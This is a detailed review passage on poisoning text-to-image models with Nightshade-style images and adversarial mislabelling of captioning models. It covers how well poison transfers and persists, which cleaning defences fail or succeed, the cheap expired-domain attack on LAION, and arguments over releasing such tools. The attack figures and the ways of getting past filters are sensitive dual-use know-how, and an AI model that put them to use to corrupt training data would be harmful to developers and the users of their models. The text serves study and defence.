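An attacker who can't obtain the target model has to prepare the poison with another, called a surrogate model. Shan and colleagues tried every pairing of their four models, with 200 poison samples for each attack. The table gives the attack success rate measured by the CLIP-based classifier.

| Surrogate model | Attack on the model trained from scratch | Attack on Stable Diffusion V2 | Attack on SDXL | Attack on DeepFloyd |
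|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion V2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The average is 91% when the surrogate and the target are the same model, and 83% for the other twelve pairings. Even the weakest result, 72%, is a successful attack, since clean models fail on less than 8% of images.

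The eight-point gap understates how much strength the poison loses, because success rates level off as they approach 100%. In the bleed-through test, 100 samples prepared with SDXL itself made SDXL fail 85% of the time. In a separate test, 200 samples prepared with the other three surrogates achieved only 72–80%. A sample from another model was therefore at most about half as effective as a matched one. This is a rough estimate, since the two tests differ by five points on the one condition they share. Still, the figure of about 100 samples per concept applies to matched poison, and an attacker who has to guess the target model would need more.

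Poison prepared with SDXL transferred best. Shan and colleagues suggest this is because SDXL, the strongest of the four models, extracts more general image features. That is plausible, but four models are too few to test it.

### Why the image encoder matters

An attacker can check a clean-label image only against the surrogate's encoder, $E_S$. To make a photograph of a bird, $x$, pass for a picture of a chandelier, $x'$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ such that

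$$E_S(x + \delta) \approx E_S(x').$$

The target model trains on the output of its own encoder, $E_T(x + \delta)$. If the two encoders are the same, the attack carries over unchanged. If they respond very differently to small changes, $\delta$ barely affects the output of $E_T$, and the target in effect trains on an ordinary bird image with a correct caption, which helps it learn the concept the poison was meant to corrupt.

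Dirty-label poison doesn't have this weakness. Any good encoder will represent a photograph of a chandelier as a chandelier, so a false caption works about as well against one model as another.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 share an image encoder, so poison prepared for one produces the same latent representation in the other. Transfer between Stable Diffusion V2 and SDXL is a slightly harder test because the two models use different encoders, but those encoders have the same design.

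CLIP is a more distant encoder. Shan and colleagues think Nightshade's alterations have little effect on it because CLIP learns to match images with text, while a generator's encoder learns to reproduce images and may be more sensitive to fine detail. Encoders trained for the same purpose are more likely to share a weakness.

DeepFloyd doesn't fit this explanation easily. It generates pixels directly, without an encoder that compresses a picture into a latent grid, yet poison prepared with the other three models succeeded against it 79–90% of the time. The Nightshade paper doesn't explain what served as DeepFloyd's feature extractor. The four models also differ in size, text encoder and training data, so the table can't show how much of the loss comes from the image encoder alone.

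### Further training on clean data

Shan and colleagues also considered an attacker who succeeds once and then stops publishing poison. They took a Stable Diffusion V2 model poisoned with 500 samples and trained it on increasing numbers of clean image-text pairs chosen at random from LAION. The attack success rate declined, but it was still 84% after 200,000 pairs.

That is twice the amount of clean data in the original update, but only one three-thousandth of the roughly 600 million pairs in the model's first training run. If the poisoned concept was as common in the new data as in the original, 200,000 new pairs would contain about 330 pictures of it, fewer than the 500 poison samples. A second full training run would include nearly a million such pictures. The experiment shows that a couple of routine updates may not repair a concept, but it can't show that the damage is permanent.

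There are also signs that the clean data did more than the 84% suggests. In the transfer test, the same model failed 87% of the time after an attack with only 200 samples and no clean training afterwards. By that comparison, training on the 200,000 clean pairs helped about as much as removing 300 of the 500 poison samples beforehand. The 84% figure is also for the largest of the three doses tested (100, 300 and 500 samples), which is five times what Nightshade needs for a successful attack.

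Models that have imploded recover differently. Ding and colleagues started with a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model in which they had poisoned 500 concepts with clean-label samples, then trained it on clean data. The share of images that matched their prompts rose as follows:

| Clean pairs after the attack | Images that match the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 70% |
| 20,000 | 72% |
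| 30,000 | 73% |
| Model never poisoned | 90% |

With 30,000 pairs, the model regained half the accuracy it had lost, and more than half of that gain came from the first 5,000. The last 20,000 pairs added only three points. At that pace, a full recovery would take at least another 100,000 pairs, and probably more if the improvement kept slowing.

This is still a much faster start than for the single poisoned concept, although the studies measured success differently. A likely reason is that any correctly captioned picture helps restore the general link between words and images, while mainly pictures of dogs and similar animals help restore "dog". In the imploded model, the poisoned and unpoisoned concepts also improved by about the same amount, as we would expect if most of the damage was general.

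Ding and colleagues conclude that going back to the last clean version of a model is probably more efficient than retraining an imploded one. Shan and colleagues also see few alternatives to this once a model has trained on poison. But the developer has to notice the damage first. Developers would easily notice a model that produces noise, but they could miss a single corrupted concept through several updates, and the older version might then contain the poison too.

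Neither experiment includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later stage of training that rewards a generator for images people prefer. *The Alignment Illusion* reports that this stage can weaken earlier poison. Its researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that prompts for "joker" produced images of Donald Trump, and the effect gradually diminished when they applied RLHF with clean rewards. But they used various joker prompts during RLHF, so the training targeted the damaged concept. A developer who didn't know about the attack might include few of them.

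RLHF has become common since the Nightshade tests. The same work surveyed 14 generators and found none that had reported using RLHF before May 2025, but every model with a public technical report since August 2025 had used it. Poison may therefore not last as long in newer models as it did in tests on Stable Diffusion V2.

### Old poison and newer models

An altered image can stay online for years while developers replace their models. The three finished models in the transfer table came out in 2022 and 2023, and the model trained from scratch follows a design from 2021. The table includes one limited test of whether poison made with an older model works on its successor. Samples prepared with Stable Diffusion V2 succeeded 87% of the time on that model and 78% of the time on SDXL, which replaced it. Transfer from SDXL to Stable Diffusion V2 was more successful, at 85%.

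The next change, from U-Nets to transformers, was larger. In the survey, SDXL, DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 are U-Net models, while Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage 3.0, Z-Image Turbo and LongCat-Image, released between October 2024 and December 2025, use transformers. These are trained by flow matching, in which the network learns the direction from noise to picture. The survey covers no later models and no image encoders, so it doesn't show which encoders the open models of 2026 use. At least one encoder changed substantially, since Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 store 16 numbers at each location of the latent grid, compared with four in SDXL.

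*The Alignment Illusion* tests a Nightshade-style attack on one of the newer designs. The paper, first released in June 2025 and since revised, mainly studies BadReward, an attack that poisons the preference data used in RLHF. For comparison, the researchers ran Nightshade during supervised fine-tuning of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each attack tried to make prompts about one thing produce images that contained another.

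| Prompted subject | Intended addition | SDXL, clean | SDXL, poisoned | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident | Blood | 3% | 44% | 5% | 84% |
| Attractive lady | Black skin | 2% | 45% | 2% | 92% |
| CEO | Baldness | 5% | 75% | 9% | 67% |
| Fruit | Strawberry | 9% | 91% | 6% | 94% |
| Cat | Anime style | 4% | 50% | 0% | 52% |
| Old | Eyeglasses | 27% | 89% | 8% | 63% |

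The percentages are the share of images in which the intended addition appeared, as judged by a majority of three AI models. This measure differs from the attack success rate in the Nightshade paper. A picture of a bald CEO counts as a success here, but the Nightshade classifier would count it as a failed attack because it still shows a CEO. A meaningless smear would count as a failure here and a success under Nightshade's measure. The rates for SDXL are mostly lower than the 91% in the transfer table, but this is not a failed replication because the goals and measures are different.

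Averaged over the six goals, poisoning raised the rate from 8% to 66% on SDXL and from 5% to 75% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a newer design. The newer design may not be more vulnerable, though. Most of the percentages are consistent with samples of only 64 images each, and with samples that small, a ten-point gap between two percentages could easily be chance.

The researchers used a poison share of 2% for BadReward and for their training curves of poisoned fine-tuning, which run to 768 poison samples. If the Nightshade comparison used the same share, its poison was ten times as concentrated as when Shan and colleagues tested 200 poison samples in an update of 100,000 pairs. The comparison also tested fine-tuning, where an attacker has much less clean data to overcome than in a model's main training run.

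Whether the Nightshade comparison tells us anything about old images depends mainly on which encoder the poison targeted, which the main text doesn't specify. BadReward assumes that the attacker knows the target system's encoder. If the researchers prepared the Nightshade samples the same way, the results show that someone can make new poison for a new model, which is much less surprising than old poison continuing to work.

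It is also unclear whether the samples in the Nightshade comparison directly contained the target concept. The researchers describe the images used to poison fine-tuning that way when they discuss the training curves. If the same was true of the Nightshade comparison, the samples were closer to dirty-label poison, and the choice of encoder would hardly matter.

Neither paper reports a direct test, in which poison images prepared with SDXL or an earlier model would be used unchanged to update Stable Diffusion 3.5. Timing also favours the developer, because an artist has to choose a surrogate before publishing, while a developer who collected the image can train on it years later with an encoder that didn't exist when it was published. Artists can replace the images on their own websites, but not the copies already in someone's dataset.

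### Retraining from scratch on the same data

Poison can damage a model trained from scratch, even when the poison was prepared with a different model. In the first column of the transfer table, 200 such samples made the model fail 87–90% of the time. Neither the Nightshade paper nor the work by Ding and colleagues reports discarding a poisoned model and training a replacement on exactly the same pairs.

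Ding and colleagues trained models from scratch with the same proportions of clean and poisoned data they had used to update Stable Diffusion 1.5. With 500 concepts under dirty-label attack, the number of images that passed both thresholds fell by about 60% in the updated model and by about a third in the model trained from scratch. Cross-attention maps for "apple", which they had poisoned, and "turtle", which they hadn't, showed scattered noise in both an updated model and one trained from scratch.

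This kind of damage would probably return if a developer retrained on the poisoned update alone. But a developer who starts again would normally use the whole collection, including the clean data behind the original model, which could change the result. Suppose 200 poison samples corrupt "dog" during an update of 100,000 pairs. In a new training run on 600 million pairs, the same 200 samples would be mixed with hundreds of thousands of dog pictures. Shan and colleagues measured a ratio of one poison sample for every fifty related clean images, and at that ratio the attack would need more than 10,000 samples to succeed.

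That estimate extrapolates far beyond the model tested, but if it holds, retraining from scratch would repair "dog" without the developer having to find the poison. Rare concepts such as "alien" would be less safe. A developer who also changes the image encoder while retraining might disable some of the clean-label poison, but any dirty-label poison would remain.

### Whether implosion transfers

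The transfer table covers attacks on one concept at a time. When Shan and colleagues poisoned hundreds of concepts at once, they prepared the poison with the same model they attacked, so the implosion results for SDXL and the model trained from scratch don't show whether the damage transfers to other models.

Ding and colleagues used the same mislabelled images, made with Stable Diffusion 1.5, to poison versions 1.5 and 2.1 as well as SDXL, and all three degraded badly. This is good evidence that implosion isn't peculiar to one model. But the poison was dirty-label and didn't depend on any encoder, so the result isn't evidence that altered images can cause implosion across different encoders. Their main clean-label tests used version 1.5. Repeating them on SDXL or Stable Diffusion 3.5 would test this, but repeating them on version 2.1 wouldn't, because it shares an encoder with version 1.5.

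The missing result matters because thousands of artists using the same tool would probably all rely on the same surrogate. If the target model's encoder differed from the surrogate's, all their attacks would weaken at once. Attackers can make up for this with more samples when poisoning a single concept, but implosion already required poisoning about 5% of the training data in the most favourable published case. If transferred samples were about half as effective, as they were on SDXL, attackers might need 10%. They could need even more, because each altered image that fails to transfer adds a correctly captioned picture to the training data, which helps keep the model working.

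## Whether poisoned images get through data cleaning

A poisoned image can harm a generator only if it is still in the dataset, and still misleading, when training begins. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, surveyed 13 generators released between 2022 and 2024. This is a different Wu from the one who studied hateful memes, and four of the six authors also worked on Nightshade. Nine of the ten generators with documented training data used images from the internet. Before training, developers may select, deduplicate, resize, filter and recaption the images they collect, and any of these steps could remove poison, even by accident.

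### Selection, deduplication and resizing

Developers often keep only images that score well for visual quality. Wu and colleagues tested a quality filter on images they had altered themselves, and it removed 6% of the poisoned images and 5% of the clean ones. Deleting images at random would have worked almost as well, which isn't surprising because the alterations are meant to be nearly invisible.

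Neither team tested deduplication as a defence. It probably does little against Nightshade samples, because each one starts from a different photograph, but it would remove repeated uploads of the same altered picture. If an artist replaces a picture on their website with an altered version but an unaltered copy survives elsewhere, deduplication might keep either one.

Resizing is also largely untested. In the Nightshade experiments, Shan and colleagues altered images that they had already cropped to a standard input size, so the results provide little evidence on whether the poison still works when a developer downloads a large artwork and shrinks it. Martin and colleagues report that Glaze, which makes similar alterations, keeps some of its effect after compression and moderate rescaling, but this is only indirect evidence about Nightshade.

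### Filters that look for suspicious pairs

Shan and colleagues tested several filters against their own attack, generally with 300 poison samples per concept.

| Defence | Poison caught | Clean data discarded | Fall in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove pairs with unusually high training loss | 47% | 10% | under 5 points |
| Remove pairs whose caption and image match poorly | 47% | 10% | under 4 points |
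| Remove pairs with unusual effects on the model's parameters | under 32% | 10% | not reported |
| Replace every caption | – | none | under 6 points |

The caption-match filter worked much better on dirty-label poison, catching 89% while discarding the same share of clean data. It fails against Nightshade because it relies on a model like CLIP, which the alterations barely affect. The loss filter also catches many clean pairs from the web that are odd enough to produce a high loss. Some of those pairs help a model learn unusual cases, so discarding them does more harm than just shrinking the clean data by 10%.

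The paper also reports that 63% of the pairs flagged by the caption-match filter were poison. That figure depends on how much of the test set is poison, and together with the other two rates it implies that more than a quarter was. In an update with 100,000 clean pairs and 300 poison samples, the same filter would flag about 141 poison samples and 10,000 clean pairs. Only 1.4% of the flagged pairs would be poison, which would make checking them by hand impractical.

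Using 300 samples also favoured the attack, which needs only about 100, because removing 47% of 300 still leaves 159. But the conclusion holds for a smaller attack too. Removing 47% of 100 samples leaves 53, and Nightshade succeeded 70–80% of the time with 50.

Developers could instead watch for a sudden rise in how often a concept appears. Shan and colleagues found this unreliable because concept frequencies already vary widely between samples. When they repeatedly drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30%. Adding 300 poison samples to the data for the model trained from scratch changed the frequency of most poisoned concepts by less than 30%.

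The method should work better for continued training. If an update had about 160 clean images of a concept, adding 300 poison samples would raise the count to about 460, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. The increase wouldn't show which images were poisoned, though, and news or fashion can cause a similar one. The count also wouldn't rise if artists altered pictures they were going to publish anyway.

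### Detectors trained on poisoned examples

All these filters test for side effects of poisoning. A developer who can obtain the poisoning tool can look for the altered images more directly, by making many of them and training a detector to recognise them. Shan and colleagues assumed that developers would know how the poison was made, but left such customised filters for future work.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, took this approach. The system detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and passed 100% of clean ones. UTSA's *Researchers show AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk* and the LightShed project page call the 99.98% figure "accuracy", but the paper's abstract gives it as the true positive rate, the share of poisoned images detected.

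In the system Martin and colleagues describe, a neural network learns to suppress the content of a picture and reconstruct only the alteration. The system then measures the reconstruction's entropy, roughly how much information it contains. The reconstruction should be nearly blank for a clean image, but its entropy exceeds a threshold if the image has been altered. Subtracting the reconstructed alteration from the image produces a cleaned version.

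The low rate of false alarms matters as much as the detection rate. Finding no false alarms in a finite test set doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, but even at one per thousand clean images, a developer would lose only 100 clean pairs from an update of 100,000. The caption-match filter would discard 10,000 and miss half the poison. Speed is also unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since dataset builders already run a model over billions of pairs to score captions.

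Shan and colleagues argued that even if developers could detect Nightshade images, the tool would still serve artists as a "do-not-train" mark, because developers would have to leave the images out. This fallback fails if developers can remove the alteration, because they can then train on the artist's work. In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Foerster said the research was meant to show that artists need better protection.

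In December 2025, Martin and colleagues examined why these alterations are detectable. They compared clean and altered images by their internal representations in a network and by their spatial frequencies, meaning how much of each image is coarse shapes or fine detail. In every case they evaluated, the alterations were structured and closely followed the image's content. Altered images still grouped mainly by subject, with smaller differences that depended on the protection tool. The alterations also strengthened frequencies along directions already prominent in the image, whereas random noise would have spread across all directions.

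This makes it more plausible that LightShed recognises something general about the alterations rather than a quirk of its test images. The study also found that applying one protection tool after another made the altered images easier to detect, so using both Glaze and Nightshade may make an artist's images easier to detect than using one. The study doesn't show that every possible alteration can be detected, because LightShed learns from examples of known tools, and a substantially different tool might require new examples and retraining.

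The Chicago laboratory doesn't seem to have published a technical reply to LightShed. Its Glaze website does have a response to an earlier removal method by Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it up with an upscaling model. The laboratory says that the method's effect on Glaze varies considerably between styles and artists, and that Glaze 2.1 protects better than earlier versions. It also acknowledges that the original attack code produced better images than its own imitation. Martin and colleagues report that heavily textured art is harder to clean than flat areas of colour. None of this directly concerns whether Nightshade can be detected.

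### Recaptioning

Web captions are often poor, so many developers now discard them and have a vision-language model describe each image. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, every documented generator from DALL-E 3 (2023) onwards used captions written this way. OpenAI and Google used their own captioning models, while the others used models that anyone can download.

Recaptioning removes ordinary dirty-label poison. If someone posts a photograph of a statue with a caption about a cat, the captioning model describes a statue, and that description replaces the false caption. Nightshade poison survives because its captions are already correct. When Shan and colleagues recaptioned a poisoned dataset, the new captions often still named the poisoned concept or something related, and the generator's own image encoder still gave it misleading features.

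But an attacker can also target the captioning model. They can alter a photograph of a statue so that people still see a statue but the model describes a cat. Wu and colleagues call this adversarial mislabelling. The developer's own software then produces a dirty-label pair, even though the attacker has no direct control over the captions.

For this attack, the attacker has to know about the captioning model rather than the generator's image encoder, and several developers may use the same captioning model. Like other dirty-label pairs, a statue captioned as a cat misleads almost any generator, whatever its image encoder. Failed samples also help the developer less, because a failed Nightshade image adds a correct example of the concept under attack, whereas a statue that the captioning model recognises does little to protect "cat".

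Wu and colleagues tested the attack on three open captioning models (LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM). The models gave the false caption the researchers wanted to 71–73% of the altered images from LAION-Aesthetic and 89–93% of those from a second collection of photographs. Rewording the caption request made little difference.

They then trained generators on the results. They further trained three finished models on 12,500 image-caption pairs, of which 25% were poisoned, with 125 poison samples (1%) for each of 25 concepts. They also trained one Stable Diffusion 1.5 model from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, of which about 2.5% were poisoned, with 500 samples for each of 25 concepts. These counts include only images that had already received a false caption, so an attacker would need to get more altered images than this into the dataset.

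| Generator | Training | Attack success rate, altered images | Attack success rate, ordinary dirty-label poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Continued | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | Continued | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | Continued | 99% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | From scratch | 97% | not reported |

A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed on 9% of images by the same measure. FLUX uses the newer transformer design, so its result shows that this design doesn't prevent concept poisoning once false pairs are in the training data. Wu and colleagues describe their samples as more potent than ordinary dirty-label poison, but the advantage is clear only for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

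Smaller doses also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where 25 samples per concept raised the failure rate from 9% to 58%, and 50 raised it to 82%. These doses aren't directly comparable with Nightshade's, because the model was updated on only an eighth as many pairs as the 100,000 used in the Nightshade tests. The failure rates also cover only the attacked concepts. With a quarter of the data poisoned, some failures could reflect general damage to the model, although the researchers say the pictures often matched the attacker's chosen replacement.

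### Defences for the captioning model

A developer can compress or blur a copy of each image before captioning it, which may remove the alteration, then train on the original so that the generator loses no image quality. Wu and colleagues tested three such treatments against the basic attack, then against a version adapted by someone who knew the defence in detail.

| Treatment of the copy | Images given the false caption, basic | Images given the false caption, adapted | Attack success rate, basic | Attack success rate, adapted |
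|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

Similarly, the caption-match filter removed all of the basic poison and 5% of the clean data, but only 6% of the adapted poison. The researchers ran these tests on the four pairs of concepts that were easiest to attack, so a typical attack might do worse.

They also tried two more demanding defences. One uses a diffusion model to strip possible alterations from every image, and it cut the adapted attack's rate of false captions to 1.7%. But it also degraded clean images so much that their new captions became less accurate, and more than a quarter of the training set would fall below the usual cutoff for how well a caption matches its image. A generator trained on clean images with these captions did poorly. When prompted for two birds on rocks, it produced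 a picture without any birds.

Cleaning also takes too much computing time to be practical at scale. Cleaning 50,000 images took over 26 days on one GPU. At that rate, 600 million images would need about 7.5 million GPU hours, fifty times the amount reported for training the first Stable Diffusion. Faster hardware would reduce that time, but probably not enough to make such cleaning routine.

In the other defence, three captioning models each write a caption for the image. Choosing among the captions with some randomness reduced false captions to 38% and the attack success rate to 60%. Always choosing the caption that best matched the image raised false captions to 99%, because the adapted images were designed to score well on that match. Nvidia already uses several captioning models for its SANA generator, but to improve caption quality rather than as a defence.

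Keeping the captioning model private gives only partial protection. The basic attack misled captioning models it was not designed against less than 1% of the time. A stronger version succeeded 73% of the time on LLaVA, 81% on BLIP-3 and 19% on CogVLM. It also misled Microsoft's commercial captioning service on 42% of images and Google's on 45%. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the images that had misled each service, the attack success rate was 82% for Microsoft's and 73% for Google's.

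That version was also difficult to filter, even though the researchers had not adapted it to any filter. The caption-match test removed only 13% of the samples. The researchers informed both companies, and Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact. The experiment used services sold to customers, so it doesn't establish that either company's own image generator is vulnerable.

No defence in these tests was at once cheap to run, reliable and harmless to clean data. But the tests didn't include a detector trained on examples of the altered images, as LightShed was trained on Nightshade. That approach worked far better against Nightshade than general filters did, so leaving it out is a large gap in the evidence that adversarial mislabelling can get through data cleaning.

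### Filtering and rollback after many attacks

Ding and colleagues conclude that traditional poisoning defences can't prevent implosion. Weak filters are unlikely to prevent it because they would leave too much poison in the data. In the test with 500 poisoned concepts, 20,000 of the 50,000 pairs were poison. A filter that caught 47% of the poison and discarded 10% of the clean data would leave 10,600 poison pairs and 27,000 clean ones, so 28% of the remaining data would be poison. That is more than the 20% that did serious damage in the test with 250 concepts. A detector that caught 99.98% of the poison would leave about four poison pairs.

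If poisoned images get through cleaning, the main remedy is to roll back to a version of the model saved before it was trained on them. The alternative is machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular images from the finished model, but Shan and colleagues consider it impractical at the scale of image generators.

Rolling back to an earlier model doesn't clean the dataset, so a developer has to discard the new images, including the useful ones, or risk the same damage again. It also can't help a developer whose first model was trained from scratch on poisoned data, because no clean version exists. It works best for developers who save each version and test it on a fixed, broad list of prompts before release.

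### Evidence from deployed models

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that Nightshade or a similar tool damaged a production image generator. All the successful attacks described so far took place in experiments where researchers added the poison to the training data themselves.

The absence of reports is weak evidence that such damage hasn't happened. A developer who found poisoned images would have commercial reasons not to disclose them, and one who rolled back the model before release would have no public failure to explain. Damage to a single concept might also go unnoticed or look like an ordinary weakness, because generators have always drawn some things badly. Outsiders can rarely check, because they can't inspect the training data. Three of the 13 generators in the survey by Wu and colleagues had no usable documentation of their data or captions.

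It is equally weak evidence that filters are working. Too few altered images may have reached any one training set to matter, or the encoders may have differed too much for the alterations to work. Shan and colleagues also informed Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI before publishing, so those companies could have changed their data collection without announcing it.

The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against implosion than against damage to single concepts, because artists who had used the tool would have strong reason to publicise a popular generator that produced noise. Even if a generator did visibly fail, poisoning might not be the cause. To confirm that it was, a developer would need to find altered images in the training data, train a comparable model without them and show that the failure disappeared.

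## Misuse of poisoning tools by third parties

Nobody has publicly confirmed that poisoned images damaged a deployed generator, so the danger of releasing a tool like Nightshade still has to be judged by what people could do with it. That judgment depends partly on what counts as misuse.

In a reply to critics that DailyAI reproduces, Nightshade's developers say their goal is "not to break models, but to increase the cost of training on unlicensed ...", so that paying artists becomes a realistic alternative. In *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images*, Axios (2023) described the tool as a way to penalise AI developers without going to court.

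By that standard, an artist who alters her own drawings before posting them is using Nightshade as intended, even if this damages a model. Poisoning becomes misuse when it serves another purpose or harms people who had permission to use the images. A developer who believes scraping is lawful would call the artist an attacker too.

### Who might misuse poison, and for what

A company might poison a concept for commercial advantage. Keegan asked Shan about an example from the Nightshade paper, in which prompts for "luxury cars" would produce Teslas. A company could also try to get a competitor's pictures blocked. In simulations for *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, 1,000 poisoned images made Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe in over 90% of attempts.

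Sabotage of a rival AI developer is harder to target, because anyone may scrape a published image. The saboteur can exclude the poisoned images from its own training data, but every other developer runs the same risk as the intended victim.

Some corporate uses of poisoning tools are legitimate. Keegan also mentioned that Disney might make models draw generic figures in place of its characters, which is close to what artists do with the tool. According to *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats*, an AFP report published by TRT World, several companies had approached Ben Zhao's team about using Nightshade. Zhao said he wanted both individual artists and companies with a lot of intellectual property to be able to protect their content.

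Someone with a political motive might attack the word for a religion, an ethnic group or a public figure. Researchers have already made a generator draw Donald Trump when asked for a joker. Common concepts take more poisoned images to corrupt, so a world-famous politician's name would be fairly hard to attack in a large model trained from scratch. The name of a small minority, a local official or a rare disease would be much easier to attack, and fewer people would notice the damage.

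Protesters may want to make AI worse in general, whether or not a developer had permission to use its data. Poisoning can also cause harm unintentionally, because an artist can't choose who downloads an altered picture, and someone may later copy it into a collection that researchers use in good faith.

Small developers are particularly exposed because they often update a finished model on a modest amount of new data and have less money for filtering, testing and retraining. But many artists object to unlicensed training by developers of any size, so the harm is clearly outside the tool's purpose only when the developer had permission to use the images.

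### The argument that release is dangerous

The case against releasing the tool rests on four premises:

- Anyone can obtain it.
- A small number of images is enough.
- Damage to one concept spreads to others.
- Anyone can get images into scraped training data.

If all of these held without qualification, a person with no special skills could break an image generator.

Nightshade is publicly available, and the home page that Shan and colleagues maintain links to it. But the *Nightshade Software User Guide* from the University of Chicago describes no way for users to choose what a model should learn in place of the poisoned concept. Someone who wanted a model to produce Teslas when prompted for "luxury cars" would probably have to write their own software, so the public program is better suited to protest than to precise sabotage.

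A French article, *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime*, reports that Nightshade has become open source and that other teams have developed variants. Access to the source code would make variants easier to develop, but the project's home page doesn't mention any release of the code.

Keeping Nightshade private would have prevented only some misuse. An attacker can make the crudest poison by giving an image a false caption, and the published paper explains the principle behind Nightshade's subtler method, which alters the image itself. The program's release helps attackers most against developers who replace scraped captions, because recaptioning removes false captions but not Nightshade's changes to the images.

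Whether a small number of images is enough depends on the developer. In the press report that Muffett reproduces, Zhao admitted that people might abuse the technique but said that harming the largest models would take thousands of samples, which is consistent with the 2% ratio of poison to related clean images. This is much less reassuring for a small developer, since a hundred samples might be enough to corrupt a concept in a modest update. Needing thousands of samples is also an obstacle only if they are hard to get into the data.

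Poisoning one concept also damages others, but mainly those closely related to it. It took hundreds of simultaneous attacks to make a model fail generally. A saboteur acting alone could plausibly ruin "dragon" and related concepts, but would need far more access to ruin the whole model.

### What access to a dataset costs

Posting an image online doesn't guarantee that anyone will train on it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* describes a weakness that removes much of this uncertainty. Many public datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains later expire, and whoever takes one over controls what later users download from it.

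The researchers calculated that in 2023, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,800 of its 408 million listed images, would have cost no more than $60 a year. They tested the effects of an attack only on local copies and did not poison the public dataset.

$60 would buy about as many poison images as the implosion experiments used, but they would make up a far smaller share of the training data. When Shan and colleagues damaged a model trained from scratch with 50,000 poison samples, the poison share was 4.8%, which is 480 times what $60 would buy. Even their mildest test of many attacks on that model used 1%, a hundred times as much. The $60 attack wouldn't come close to breaking a model trained on all of LAION-400M unless general damage depends only on the number of poison images, which seems unlikely.

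The buyer wouldn't easily corrupt a single concept either, because they control the images but not their captions. If the captions were a random sample, the buyer would control 0.01% of the pairs for any given concept. By the 2% relation, they would need 200 times as many.

An attacker who controlled images with suitable captions would do better. The researchers' simulations used 1,000 such images, from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. If "alien" and "portrait" are as common in LAION-400M as in LAION-Aesthetic, corrupting "alien" would take about 1,000 samples and corrupting "portrait" about 270,000. An attacker with a modest budget might therefore be able to corrupt a rare concept.

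After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. A table in the same paper still marks all six as lacking hashes, presumably because it describes the datasets before the warning. The researchers also added a check to the most popular download program, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests they observed, but it protects only users who turn it on. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

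Exact checks also reject a lot of harmless data, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A developer who insisted on exact matches would have lost 62% of the images still available.

Hashes don't protect against Nightshade as artists normally use it. If an artist alters a picture before the dataset's compilers first record it, the compilers compute the hash from the altered file, so later checks will find no mismatch.

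Lapsed domains mainly endanger people who build their training data from public lists, such as academic groups and small developers. The researchers counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. A large company with its own crawler or a stored copy would probably escape this attack. The researchers also looked for signs that someone had carried it out on Conceptual Captions or LAION-400M and found none. The LAION-400M versions they compared dated from 2021 and 2022, before Nightshade's release, so the search doesn't cover how people have used the tool since.

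Poisoned data must survive cleaning to affect a model. In the report reproduced by Muffett, Vitaly Shmatikov, a professor at Cornell University, said in 2023 that researchers did not yet know of robust defences. He added that attacks on modern models outside the laboratory "could be just a matter of time". LightShed has since provided a strong defence against Nightshade, but nobody has shown an equally strong one against poison that deceives captioning models.

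### The case for release

Supporters of the tool say the alternatives are weak. Shan and colleagues argue that artists can't enforce a request to leave their work out of training data, or even verify that a company has honoured it. A developer loses nothing by ignoring such a request unless the images might damage its model.

Shan told Keegan that the underlying problem was an imbalance of power between artists and large companies. He compared poisoning with digital rights management, the technical locks on copyrighted files, which can protect creators but which companies have also misused. He thought some collateral damage was worth accepting to give artists a way to fight back.

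How much damage is worth accepting depends partly on whether poisoning changes what companies do. Zhao told Scientific American that slower or more expensive training could in theory encourage them to pay for image rights. No published evidence seems to connect a licensing agreement to Nightshade. When Keegan interviewed Shan, within weeks of the paper's appearance, Adobe and Getty already offered generators that they said used only licensed images, so those products can't be a response to the tool's release.

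LightShed has already weakened the argument that poison can at least serve as a "do-not-train" mark, and the University of Chicago guide's advice is also hard to reconcile with that argument. The guide recommends against labelling altered images as Nightshaded because developers could then easily find and filter them out. If the main aim were to keep images out of training, a label would be the simplest way to do it.

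The advice makes more sense as deterrence. A developer who can't tell which pictures on a website are poisoned has a reason to avoid the whole site or to ask for permission. But the secrecy also harms researchers who would leave the pictures out if they could recognise them.

It is hard to make the costs of poisoning fall mainly on large companies, as intended. These companies have the most money to pay artists, but they also have the most to spend on detectors, and their huge datasets dilute the poison. Smaller developers have fewer defences and are less able to pay for licences.

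### Adoption and the protest movement

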